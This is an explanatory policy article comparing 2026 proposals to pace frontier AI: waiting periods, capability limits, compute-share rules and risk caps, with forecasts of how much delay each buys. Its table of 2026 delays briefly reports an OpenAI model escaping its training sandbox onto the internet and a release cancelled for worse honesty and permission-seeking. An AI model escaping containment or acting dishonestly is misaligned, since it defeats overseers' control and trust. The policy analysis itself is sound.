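Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Amodei calls it an experiment and may lengthen it. The wait is about half of the 20 business days (four weeks) that is appropriate for a full evaluation in most cases under the European Code. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, safety work with the new model can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use.

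That exemption makes sense because researchers need the model to study it. But AI Futures expects most research to mix safety and capability work. If B finds a way to make C follow instructions more reliably, C may become safer and more useful. An auditor would have to decide whether Northlake had broken the rule.

### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Their reason, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

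Requiring proof of adequate safeguards at each limit is closer to nuclear licensing than a fixed number of days is, because the evidence determines how long the wait lasts. But a nuclear operator has to convince a regulator, and OpenAI has not named anyone who would judge the evidence. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI also has not said where the first limit would be or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

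According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the two plans differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI relies on an agreement between developers and gives governments no specific role, while Amodei wants a law, though he welcomed OpenAI's measure, perplexity, as a step towards a common way of measuring capability.

### Four options for a government

AI Futures set out its options in the summer of 2026. It would start with the simplest option and move towards better ones that are harder to run.

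The simplest way to slow releases is to temporarily pause improvements to frontier models. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. Companies could still prepare data for later and find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

After that, the government could let companies resume some research under a rule on how they divide their computing power. For example, at least 70% could serve outside customers and 25% could go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used the safety share to improve its models would therefore pay the whole cost of work that benefited its rivals.

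A different rule would make companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it in their research. This is a longer version of Amodei's wait. AI Futures would choose either this rule or the one on computing power.

The most ambitious option is a limit on risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. AI Futures admits that this is enormously high. If three companies each stayed exactly at the limit, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months:

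1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40

AI Futures prefers a good version of this option because it rewards a company for becoming safer as well as for slowing down. It also lets more of the delay come late, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. But nobody can reliably calculate such a risk, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates.

The proposals compare as follows:

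| Proposal | What starts the wait | What must happen | Who can extend it | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's tests, June | A planned release above a computation threshold | Outside tests for four dangers | The government, by blocking the release | How long the tests may take |
| Amodei's waiting period, November | Training produces a much more capable model | 60 to 90 days without using it to improve future models | A qualified agency | What counts as "much more capable" |
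| Anthropic's own wait | Training ends on a model that advances the frontier | 14 days of safety work only | Anthropic | How outsiders would check |
| OpenAI's limits | A model reaches an agreed limit | The developer demonstrates adequate safeguards | Nobody named | The first limit, the judge and the penalty |
| Government pause | A government order | All computing power serves customers | The government | When to end the pause |
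| Shares of computing power | The rule takes effect | Companies meet the minimum shares | The government, by adjusting the shares | How much secrecy safety research needs |
| Older models only | Training ends | About nine months pass | The government | What counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Assessors estimate too high a risk | The company reduces it | The assessors, through their estimates | How to estimate the risk |

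### The delays of 2026

Developers have already shown that they can slow down. The main cases are these:

| What the company did | Date and length | Stated reason | What it did in the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused part of its training | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its models were approaching or crossing danger thresholds | Extended its monitoring |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned run | Still on hold on 18 August | Cyber risk | Tested models and safeguards in smaller runs |
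| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | September | A model got out of its training sandbox and onto the internet | Safety and security work |
| OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty and asking permission | Released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | More time for security and alignment | Moved staff and repaired its systems |
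| Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models | In force on 30 November | Its filters for misuse needed to improve | Worked on the filters |

OpenAI's September pause and the cancelled release had a modest effect on its main release dates. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, compared with an average of 58 days between the company's main models. OpenAI also released cheaper models during that period. It says the pause had a "real competitive cost" but has not quantified it.

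Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

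That is a lot of repair work, though the number doesn't measure how serious the issues were. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has made enough progress to resume. Its smaller research projects continue in the meantime, so the delay holds back one large training run but leaves much of the company's other capabilities work unaffected.

Investors did not seem alarmed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because other news may have moved the price.

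### How much time a wait buys

A six-week delay to one training run may hardly delay dangerous AI at all. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used AI Futures' forecasting model to estimate the effects:

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
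| 60- to 90-day wait after every model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week delay causes only two or three days of overall delay, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. A wait that applies to each new model has a larger effect because the delays add up.

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two sets of estimates agree but are not independent, and Lifland warns that the estimates are very uncertain.

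If these estimates are roughly right, Amodei's waiting period would not provide the extra year or two that he wanted in September. He could reply that the agency could extend the wait, and that his capability thresholds might delay a model for longer. AI Futures' nine-month version would also provide more time. Even a short wait is useful to reviewers if it lets them examine a model before the company uses it to help build another.

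### Rivals who do not wait

The usual objection to slowing down is that someone else will overtake. If capability elsewhere doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 during a 90-day wait:

2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7

If a rival's models could complete 10-hour tasks at the start of a 90-day wait, they would be able to complete tasks of about 17 hours by the end. A developer that made no progress during the wait would fall behind by that full difference. Under Amodei's rule, it would fall behind by less in a single wait, because it could continue its research with an older model. Repeated waits could add up to a larger loss.

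Rivals in the same country are easier to deal with, because a law can make them all wait. Without one, a careful developer puts itself at a disadvantage. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to slow down. OpenAI complains that it must make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while lawmakers work. He also acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

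Foreign rivals are a harder problem. AI Futures estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn partly from the outputs and methods of American models. American companies could speed up again if China came close, and if they used the time to protect their models from theft, they might end up further ahead.

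These figures are one group's judgement, but they make a 90-day wait look acceptable. They do not support a delay of several years by the United States alone. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take that long, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi asks him whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, since the fear of being overtaken would then no longer apply.

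### Power, incumbents and lost benefits

A regulator that can stop a model has great power over the company that makes it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, who objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials. This objection is too strong, because in June Amodei limited the power to four dangers and asked for protection against political favouritism, and in November he asked for a defined administrative process.

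Le Pogam's worry still applies to some designs more than others. An official who dislikes a company could exaggerate its risk, and AI Futures accepts that such bias would be hard to prove. A fixed wait or a fixed share of computing power leaves less room for bias because it applies equally to every frontier company. Amodei's wait brings back some discretion because the agency can extend it. A law could reduce that problem by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and allow a quick appeal.

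Le Pogam also argues that large companies can afford the lawyers and would use the rules to keep newcomers out. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so most start-ups would be exempt, though any that reached the frontier would have to comply. A waiting period costs little to follow, and it delays the leading company, which gives challengers time to catch up. Tests and audits would be a newcomer's main expenses.

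There is reason to watch what incumbents ask lawmakers to do. Diario TI reports that an Anthropic draft law that became public in October would have overridden state laws, while the proposal in Amodei's November essay would let states go further than the federal government.

Delaying a model also delays its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a better model might bring such a cure sooner. During a waiting period, however, the public can keep using existing models and may get the new one before the developer can use it for its own research. Amodei estimates that a new drug spends seven to eight years with regulators, so a 90-day delay at the start would add about 3% to that time, though this is still a real loss for patients who die in those 90 days.

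Longer delays do more harm, and a pause of several years could postpone many treatments. Such a pause would be easier to justify if the developer and its reviewers used the time to settle specific questions about safety. A government could therefore require the developer to name those questions at the start and the agency to publish the answers at the end.
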